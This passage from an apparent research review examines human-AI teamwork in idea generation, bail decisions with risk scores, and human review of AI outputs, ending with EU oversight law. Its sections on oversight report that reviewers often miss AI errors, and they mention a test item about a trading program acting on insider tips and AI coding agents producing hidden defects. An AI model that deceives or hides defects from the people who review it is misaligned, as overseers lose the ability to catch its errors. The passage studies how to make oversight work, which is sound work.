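Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or how long people read the report. Within the margin of error, the human-AI teams' click rate could be anywhere from about 6% lower to 4% higher, so a large difference is unlikely. Each extra point for text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks. At that rate, the human-AI teams' advantage of 0.32 points would correspond to only about 1% more clicks.

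### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, reports an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a day on real product problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts rated the quality of the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

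| | Quality, in standard deviations above a person alone | Proposals rated in the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Giving AI to a pair raised quality by another 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. Pairs with AI produced the most top proposals, but their lead was statistically significant only over people working alone without AI.

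These results show human augmentation but can't show synergy, because the experiment had no AI-alone arm. Many participants submitted proposals in which the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences, so GPT-4 might have scored just as well on its own.

The researchers also looked at where the gain came from. Participants wrote five ideas, chose one and developed it. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas but did not help people choose among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people and pairs with AI and 20% for picking at random. AI users still developed better ideas, because they had better ones to choose from. Choosing is one of the tasks left to people in the division-of-labour explanation, but they seem to have chosen less well when AI had helped write the ideas.

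### Questions, suggestions or a finished rewrite

The AI's role also affects the result. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people in Britain to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and speakers. They randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of four versions of GPT-4.1. One version rewrote a participant's idea, which could be at most ten words long. Another offered suggestions. A third offered analogies from other fields and then asked questions to help develop the idea. The fourth was an ordinary chatbot.

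Four people with experience in a car maker's innovation department rated the ideas. The researchers measured diversity by converting each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating its distance from the average of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated how strongly they felt the idea was their own, from 1 to 7.

| Arrangement | Quality | Diversity | Ownership |
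| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

Only the questions and the rewrites led to significantly higher quality than working without AI. The difference in quality between those two could be due to chance. The questions preserved diversity and more of participants' feeling of ownership, but participants found that they took much more effort than the rewrites.

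This experiment also lacked an AI-alone arm, though the rewriting arm comes close to one. In a sample of 20 conversations from that arm, 90% of participants accepted the AI's version without developing it further. Ideas in this arm had the highest average quality, so there is little sign that more human involvement improved quality, though it did make the ideas more varied.

Maier and colleagues note that some people using the ordinary chatbot ignored the limits of the task. This may have made their ideas look more diverse, since irrelevant ideas are also far from the average.

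In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products that students would buy for less than £40, and students rated the ideas. Questions from AI and rewrites by AI each raised quality by about half a standard deviation. Maier and colleagues say that both also made students more willing to buy the products, but their figures support this only for the questions. Willingness to buy was rated 2.51 with questions, 2.34 without AI and 2.24 with rewrites.

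### The creativity meta-analysis

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. Most of the AI systems were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or other models of that period.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | Pooled g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity: AI against humans | 100 | −0.05 | −0.26 to 0.16 |
| Creativity: humans with AI against humans | 21 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
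| Diversity: humans with AI against humans | 6 | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 |

The first two rows draw on different sets of studies, with different tasks and participants, so they do not establish that a team beats AI alone by about 0.3. Holzner and colleagues did not compare teams with AI alone, and they cite earlier work that found no significant gain from adding people to AI-generated content. Their data therefore do not fully support their conclusion that AI can support human creativity rather than replace it.

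The estimate of equality between AI and humans is also shaky. A single paper supplied 52 of the 100 effect sizes, and the researchers used an ordinary random-effects model instead of a three-level one. They checked the result by leaving out one effect size at a time, which can't show how much that paper influenced the estimate. Their funnel plot was also asymmetric, and a trim-and-fill correction, which added 24 imputed results, moved the estimate to 0.36 in favour of AI.

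People gained unequally from AI. The estimate for members of the general public was 0.65, while academics and business people showed no clear gain.

The loss of diversity is the largest effect, but it rests on only six comparisons from four studies. The effect stayed negative when the researchers removed any one comparison. In the advertising experiment, human-AI teams also wrote texts that were more alike than those of human pairs, especially when people delegated more to the AI.

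### How better ideas can leave less variety

People who ask the same model for help tend to get similar suggestions. Suppose ten people working alone each plan a story with a different plot, and judges rate the plots at 5 on average. If six of them instead use the same AI-suggested plot, which judges rate at 7, those six have better stories and the average rises to 6.2, but the group now has only five different plots. Judges rate each story separately, so the repeated plot gets a 7 every time and the average doesn't reflect the lost variety.

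Maier and colleagues could observe this change directly because participants in three of the AI arms wrote down an idea before seeing the AI's contribution. Ideas moved closer to the average of the group's original ideas after the AI rewrote them, but further from it after the AI asked questions. Using a language model therefore doesn't inevitably reduce diversity.

Whether the loss matters depends on how many ideas someone needs. A person who wants one good birthday poem loses nothing if thousands of others receive a similar one. A firm that collects many ideas and keeps the best may lose a lot. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, AI raises the average by 0.27 standard deviations, and the quality of any two AI-assisted ideas has a correlation of 0.4 because they draw on the same suggestions. If m is the expected quality of the best of n independent ideas, the best of n AI-assisted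 ideas has an expected quality of:

0.27 + √(1 − 0.4) × m

| Number of ideas | Best idea without AI | Best idea with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.21 |

A firm with one idea gets a better result using AI. With five ideas, AI makes almost no difference, and with 20 or more, the firm would do better without AI, even though its average idea would be worse.

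The correlation of 0.4 is invented, and the Procter & Gamble results don't show this kind of loss. Pairs with AI produced more top proposals, and the gap in quality between a participant's best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* treats the similar gap as evidence against homogenisation, but a participant's ideas can differ in quality and still resemble everyone else's. The content did converge in one respect. Without AI, research staff working alone proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. That helps each person produce a balanced proposal, but it gives the firm less reason to consult both departments.

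### When AI works alone

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, ran one of the few creative experiments that can test for synergy. They split story writing into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or AI agent did each step and passed the result on. Some chains were all human and some were all AI. In the rest, people took over one role, such as planning or revising, and AI did everything else. The experiment had 333 participants and produced 427 stories.

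Non-expert judges found the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, but the all-AI stories were less diverse. When people did the planning, the stories were more diverse than the all-AI ones and about as creative. Human revising also increased diversity but reduced creativity. Human drafting or reviewing added much less diversity.

None of the mixed arrangements therefore showed synergy in creativity, and the best of them matched AI alone. A publisher who wants many different stories might still prefer human planning to humans alone or AI alone. The comparison is imprecise because each arrangement had fewer than 30 chains. The human baseline may also be low, since one writer who takes a story from plan to final draft might do better than several strangers who each handle one step.

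In Li and colleagues' analysis of the edits, AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what was already in a story, while people more often removed or transformed it. This suggests that human planning increased variety because an unusual plan could survive the later AI steps. The result fits the idea that people should set the direction and leave production to AI, although human planning did not make the stories more creative.

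AI alone can also do better by revising its first attempt. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, had one GPT-4 agent propose a solution to a problem, such as how society could save water. A second agent criticised and scored it, and the first revised it until it scored 10 out of 10, which took about four exchanges. Trained human judges rated the resulting ideas as more creative than those of human pairs in all three tasks, and more creative than a single GPT-4 attempt in two of them. The single attempt beat the human pairs in two tasks.

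The experiment had no human-AI teams, but it shows a problem with some AI-alone baselines. A person who works with a chatbot often asks for several drafts. If the AI-alone arm gets only one, the team may win because of the extra revision rather than anything the person knows. A fair test would give the AI the same number of drafts.

### Who judges the work, and on what

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared research proposals by human-AI and all-human teams. Revision consistently improved the proposals. Human judges did not rate the AI-assisted proposals significantly higher, but an AI judge favoured them. An experiment that relies on an AI judge could therefore show a gain that human readers wouldn't notice.

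Hiding the source from judges, as in the Procter & Gamble experiment, prevents open prejudice for or against AI, but judges still see the style, including the length. People working alone wrote proposals averaging about 380 words without AI and nearly 900 with it. The researchers found no link between length and quality ratings among proposals written without AI. But most of those were probably far shorter than 900 words, so this is weak evidence about how judges react to much longer ones. The gain in the initial five ideas is better evidence that AI improved the substance.

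Researchers can also remove differences in style before anyone judges the ideas. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting ideas in plain, neutral language, without branded names or elaborate phrases. This makes sense for comparing product concepts, but it would be a poor way to judge stories or advertisements, where the wording is a large part of the work.

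Speed further complicates the comparison because Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis can include completion time as a measure of performance. They caution that gains in speed and in creative quality aren't equivalent for practical decisions. An AI can write an advertisement in seconds, so a team that waits for a person to read it will almost always be slower than the AI alone. The team will then show a loss on this measure even if the person improves the advertisement.

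## Judges and reviewers who may overrule the machine

Some people's job is only to accept or reject an answer a machine has already produced. Psychologists compared experts with simple statistical rules long before modern AI. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. The rules were clearly more accurate in a third to almost half of the studies, and the experts in only 6% to 16%.

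The usual argument for letting experts overrule a rule is that they can catch exceptional cases, such as Meehl's man with the broken leg, even if the rule is better on average. Courts provide some of the best data on whether experts overrule only in such cases.

### Bail judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Under the law there, judges should release most defendants while minimising misconduct before trial (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime). The judge receives a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, and usually decides from this report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the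 people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge may override the algorithm because she disagrees about a defendant's risk or because she is more lenient or strict in general. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have committed misconduct, her overrides made the decisions less accurate. A lenient judge who released more people, but always those with the lowest scores first, would match the algorithm.

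Because of the selective labels problem described earlier, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They did so in four steps:

1. They relied on the court's rota, which effectively assigns defendants to judges at random within a shift. Different judges therefore see similar defendants.
2. They took all defendants below a given risk score, and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released.
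3. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value there estimates the misconduct rate for everyone below that score, including the people judges detained.
4. They repeated this for many risk scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate that a judge had chosen.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

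The last result would be less surprising if judges detained many of the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The estimated rate if everyone had been released is 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. The 9% is very uncertain because changing the 14.7% estimate by one percentage point would change it by about six points.

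The main estimates are uncertain. The standard error is 6 points on the 90% and 14 points on the 69%, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm, based on the 90% estimate, could be close to zero or above 20%. The results also depend on steps 1 to 3. Without the random assignment, the researchers could say only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. But the extrapolation is usually short, because some judges release almost everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the outcome most favourable to judges, the estimated share who did worse than the algorithm was still 87%.

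All the judges had the risk scores, so the study compares the team with the AI alone but can't show whether the scores helped the judges.

### What sets the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues called a judge "high-skill" if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This definition is generous, but the group still beat the algorithm by 1.5 points, while the other judges trailed it by 3.5. The differences persisted. If a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point higher relative to the algorithm, her rate in the second half was about 0.7 points higher.

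The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree were not significantly associated with being in the high-skill group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, so one result of this strength could easily have occurred by chance.

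The groups seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. Both groups' predicted decisions were slightly worse than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones and the other judges' were worse, so whatever the judges added to those inputs helped only the high-skill group.

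The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct. They also overreacted to bad news. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money.

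Some of the gap between the high-skill and weaker judges may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. The high-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol. If those conditions prevent misconduct, these judges would look like better predictors even if they weren't. The weaker judges were 10 points more likely to require money for release, which then depends partly on who can pay.

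Judges may also worry about blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apart from any effect of the risk information. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny did not make their decisions more accurate.

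### A randomised trial with a different result

In the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described earlier, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the risk scores did not change the judge's error rate, and that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. A large language model deciding alone would also have done worse than the judge.

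The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the number of cases in which the judge and the algorithm agreed:

| Judge's decision | Algorithm's recommendation | Judge without scores | Judge with scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deposit | No deposit | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| No deposit | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | No deposit | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

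With the scores, disagreement fell from 30% of cases to 24%. But the share of people who had to post cash stayed at about 25%, because the judge became harsher in some cases and more lenient in others. This fits the review *Man and Machine* (2026), which concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether the algorithm beats the judge because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranks people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge. An algorithm can rank people well and still make many errors if its threshold is too strict.

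Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released. A judge demands cash bail from 25 people, including 8 of the 20, so she makes 29 errors (17 unnecessary demands and 12 wrongful releases). An algorithm, as designed, demands cash bail from 36 people, including 12 of the 20, and makes 32 errors (24 unnecessary demands and 8 wrongful releases), three more than the judge. If its threshold were raised so that it demanded cash bail only from the 25 people it rated riskiest, and they included 10 of the 20, it would make 25 errors (15 unnecessary demands and 10 wrongful releases), four fewer than the judge.

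This may not be the full explanation, because the studies also used different algorithms in different courts, and the Dane County trial could only estimate a range for the algorithm's performance. Still, a court that finds its judges outperforming an algorithm should check the threshold before concluding that the judges are better at assessing risk.

### Help that hides the errors

People who check an AI's answers often get help from an AI too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the October 2026 study that measured how much the errors of people and AI overlap, also tested two kinds of help. Sampura Research led the study, with co-authors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Some questions were about whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot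 should refuse an instruction, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning.

In one arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, so that people would not simply pick the first. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The researchers took the most common answer from three people and compared it with the answer the same model gave alone.

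Overall scores barely changed, but the types of questions people got right changed a lot. The study reports the figures for questions the AI got wrong, and the figures for questions the AI got right can be calculated from the study's other results.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People alone, compared with Sonnet | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| People with Sonnet's three answers | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
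| People alone, compared with Gemini | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| People with Gemini's smaller questions | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. With its help, people gained 7.3 points on those questions and lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%. Overall, they lost 0.8 points (0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6). The gain nearly offset the loss because it applied to almost twice as many questions.

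A reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors adds nothing by agreeing with an answer that is already right, so gains on those questions don't make up for losses on the ones the AI gets wrong. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions, and the panels answered about 500 of them correctly without help but only about 280 with it. An ideal judge who always knew whether to believe the panel or Sonnet would score 78% with the unaided panels and about 72% with the assisted ones. A company would not notice this difference if it tracked only its reviewers' overall accuracy.

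People rarely used the alternatives Sonnet gave them. On one set of deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one case, a trading program bought shares after insider tips and mentioned the tips in its report to a manager. All three unaided people correctly said the report was not deceptive, while all three who had Sonnet's list said it was, though they were less confident. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, which left people little to work out for themselves.

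The study does not establish that the help caused these changes, because the researchers ran the conditions in separate rounds and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some of the reference answers are also debatable. The effect varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently, while Sonnet's list lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. Sonnet wrote those lists without web search, although the AI-alone version had it.

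The researchers also tried using formulas to choose between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing confidence. They tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and type of help. Even the best-performing rule for each combination scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, a rule that compared consistency kept that answer, however sure the people were. On unsafe robot tasks, this rejected 39 correct human answers.

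### Confirmation bias in checking

A reviewer who knows that an AI is usually right may look for reasons to agree with it. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of helping people resist this bias, using GPT-4 and questions that most participants lacked the knowledge to answer.

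In the first study, 192 people gave a probability for each of two possible answers, talked to GPT-4, and then gave new probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. A randomly chosen half first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. This helped on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. As with Sonnet's lists, the average didn't show the change in which errors people caught, but here the change was useful.

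In the second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web, and half of them also had GPT-4's guidance on what to look up. After their research, both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Some deference is reasonable. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a reviewer should start at odds of 3 to 1 in its favour and reject an answer only if the evidence against it outweighs those odds. But as she learns more, her confidence in wrong answers should fall on average. Suppose a search finds support for 80% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding support should raise her confidence in an answer from 75% to 86%, and finding none should lower it to 50%. Her average confidence in the wrong answers would then fall to 64%. If it rises instead, she is probably searching selectively or overestimating how well a search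 exposes mistakes.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who talked to a language model beat both the model and people working alone. They think the participants' own knowledge explains much of the success. Someone who answers when she knows the answer and otherwise accepts the model's can beat both without being able to spot a bad argument. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything she knows. On the factual questions, participants who questioned the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, but they may have done this mainly on harder questions, so the result doesn't show that questioning was harmful.

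### Experiments with advice that is always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia and colleagues (2026) gave people systematically wrong AI advice. With access to the AI, the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76% (Constantin, 2026, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*). If the "I don't know" and accuracy figures are both percentages of all questions, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%.

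A confident wrong answer is usually worse than an admission of ignorance, because nobody looks any further. A reviewer who says she can't tell whether an output is correct gives her employer a reason to ask someone else.

In another of the experiments, more than 850 participants saw the advice automatically, and some were paid for accuracy. The advice lowered accuracy by about 20 points without payment and 13 points with it. Constantin writes that money barely helped. This is true of people's willingness to say "I don't know" but too pessimistic about accuracy, since payment removed about a third of the loss.

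Using only wrong advice is an efficient way to measure over-reliance, because every case tests whether people will reject an error. But it can't show whether AI advice makes people less accurate in general. Suppose that correct advice would have raised accuracy from 27% to 90%. Correct advice would then add 63 points and wrong advice would subtract 18, so any AI that was right more than 22% of the time would have improved average accuracy. The headline on Constantin's article is therefore misleading, because it doesn't mention that the advice was wrong. The design also can't show whether people distinguish good advice from bad, which would require a mix of both.

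### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, and even when the errors were off by four points, they caught only 55%.

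Suppose each time the experts disagreed with the AI, they replaced a wrong rating with a right one or vice versa. By the condition given earlier for when overruling improves accuracy, they would improve on any AI that was right less than 81% of the time (0.44/0.54). But they often didn't act on what they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right.

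The amount of checking people do is also a poor sign of how well they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not run the one test that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A manager who counted tests or asked reviewers how confident they were would learn little about which programs were safe to use.

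Reviewers can do better when the AI helps them look at the evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, people checked court files against legal requirements. An AI that cited its sources raised their accuracy by 5.3 points over 204 paired comparisons. For one class of serious error, correct rejections rose by 33 points. Reviewers' confidence rose by only 2 points, which could be chance, so they did not become overconfident as the people given wrong advice had.

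A reviewer can look up a requirement in a court file, but deciding whether a message is deceptive often takes interpretation. That may explain why AI help worked here but not in the October 2026 study. That study's researchers propose showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict, and cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which this led people to rely on the AI more appropriately. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing any advice, but they have not yet tested either idea on these questions.

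## What the findings mean for rules that require a human checkpoint

European law relies heavily on people like these judges and reviewers. The EU's AI Act lists what someone who oversees a high-risk AI system must be able to do, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions. Neither law sets a standard for how well the person must perform, which is what the experiments measure.

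### What the two laws require

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people who do this for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must be able to:

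- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a human checkpoint on every decision only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

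Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged hiring system without ever meeting Article 14. The law that postponed Article 14 also requires employers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

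Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Under those two exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

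Article 22 therefore leads to two kinds of checkpoint. In the first, a person takes a real part in the decision, which keeps it outside the ban. In the second, a person reviews the decision on request, which makes an exception to the ban more acceptable. The ban also gives organisations a reason to add a person mainly for legal cover. Data protection authorities have tried to prevent this by issuing guidance that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

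The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), but talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own. The existing Article 22 remains law for now.

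### Checking the step or checking the result

A regulator can judge oversight by whether a competent person with the power to intervene is present at a given step, or by whether the person, machine and procedure together give better results than the alternatives. Article 14 contains some of each. Its stated aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights concerns results, but its list of requirements describes the person at the step. It doesn't specify how many errors that person must catch or require anyone to compare the supervised system with the AI alone or the person alone.

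Judging oversight by the human's role can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by outcomes. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, most mammograms had one human reader instead of two, so a regulator who counted readers would have judged oversight weaker. Yet the programme found more cancers, with no sign of an increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues had full power to overrule the algorithm, but on average their overrides increased misconduct.

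Checking that a human is present is much easier than measuring results. An inspector can find out in a day whether a trained person is on duty and whether the stop button works. Measuring results requires outcome data, which may arrive late or not at all.

A duty to be aware of automation bias looks only at the person, and meeting it can make the team's decisions worse. In the earlier example, a person and an AI disagree on 38 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 24 of them. If the person sides with the AI in 70% of these disagreements, regardless of which is right, the team scores about 77. If a warning about automation bias lowers that share to 50%, over-reliance errors fall from about 10 to 7, but under-reliance errors rise from about 7 to 12, and the team's score drops to 75. Article 14 names only over-reliance, although the radiologists and online workers described earlier gave the AI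 too little weight.

The AI Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that an awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time the reviewer has for each case.

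Even the two-person rule for biometric matches works well only if the checks are arranged well. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 4%. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, both would confirm about 10%. Some correlation is likely, because both checkers look at a pair of faces that the system selected as similar. If each checker also independently rejects 5% of true matches, the rule will block nearly 10% of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to someone the system wrongly identifies.

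### The case against relying on checkpoints

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people can't reliably provide the oversight required. They often accept wrong outputs, and when they overrule the algorithm, they often make the decision worse. Second, the policies legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check reassures the public and lets agencies adopt algorithms they couldn't otherwise defend. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on a frontline employee who had little chance of preventing it.

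Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification.

The later evidence supports much of the first criticism but weakens its strongest version, that oversight doesn't work. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, but some did better, and the reviewers of court files generally outperformed their AI. People can sometimes do the job, and finding out which arrangements allow it takes evidence. This strengthens the case for testing oversight in advance.

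If a team does worse than the AI alone, a reader of the meta-analyses might conclude that the person should be removed. Green concludes instead that an agency that can't make oversight work perhaps shouldn't use the algorithm. As general policies, both fit the 2024 averages poorly. Teams did much better than humans alone, so dropping the AI would usually have reduced accuracy. There was also no sign that teams did worse on average than the AI alone, so the averages don't support removing the person. Either response could be right for a particular task.

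His proposal has its own difficulties. Reviewers who know they are in a trial may check more carefully than they will after a year of routine, so a single test before launch isn't enough. A small town can't run a large trial, although several towns using the same system could share one. The burden of proof is also uneven if it applies only to the algorithm, because an agency whose staff make poor decisions can keep making them without showing any evidence.

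### Rare and severe errors

The referee of the 2024 meta-analysis who expected synergy to become rare as AI improved still saw a reason to keep humans involved. In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, the referee argues that people insist on human involvement in high-stakes work because they worry about unusual cases, where even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system. Average performance doesn't capture the benefit of having a human involved in such cases. The journal's editors singled out this point as particularly important and told the researchers to address it.

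In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues added the comparison with the human alone, for settings that rule out full automation. They also added a passage suggesting that researchers combine different errors into one measure, weighted by each error's expected cost.

The first reply doesn't really answer the referee, because the gain over the human alone is an average, like the synergy figure, and either could mask a rise in severe errors. The second reply answers the referee, but only by proposing future work. The pooled results still depend on the performance measures used in the original experiments.

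Whether human review helps can depend on how heavily catastrophic errors are weighted. Suppose an AI makes ordinary errors in 2% of cases and catastrophic ones in 0.1%. Human review raises the ordinary error rate to 3%, because reviewers change some correct answers to wrong ones, but halves the catastrophic rate to 0.05%.

| Per 10,000 cases | AI alone | AI with review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary errors | 200 | 300 |
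| Catastrophic errors | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 96.95% |
| Total cost if a catastrophe equals 10 ordinary errors | 300 | 350 |
| Total cost if it equals 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Total cost if it equals 100 | 1,200 | 800 |

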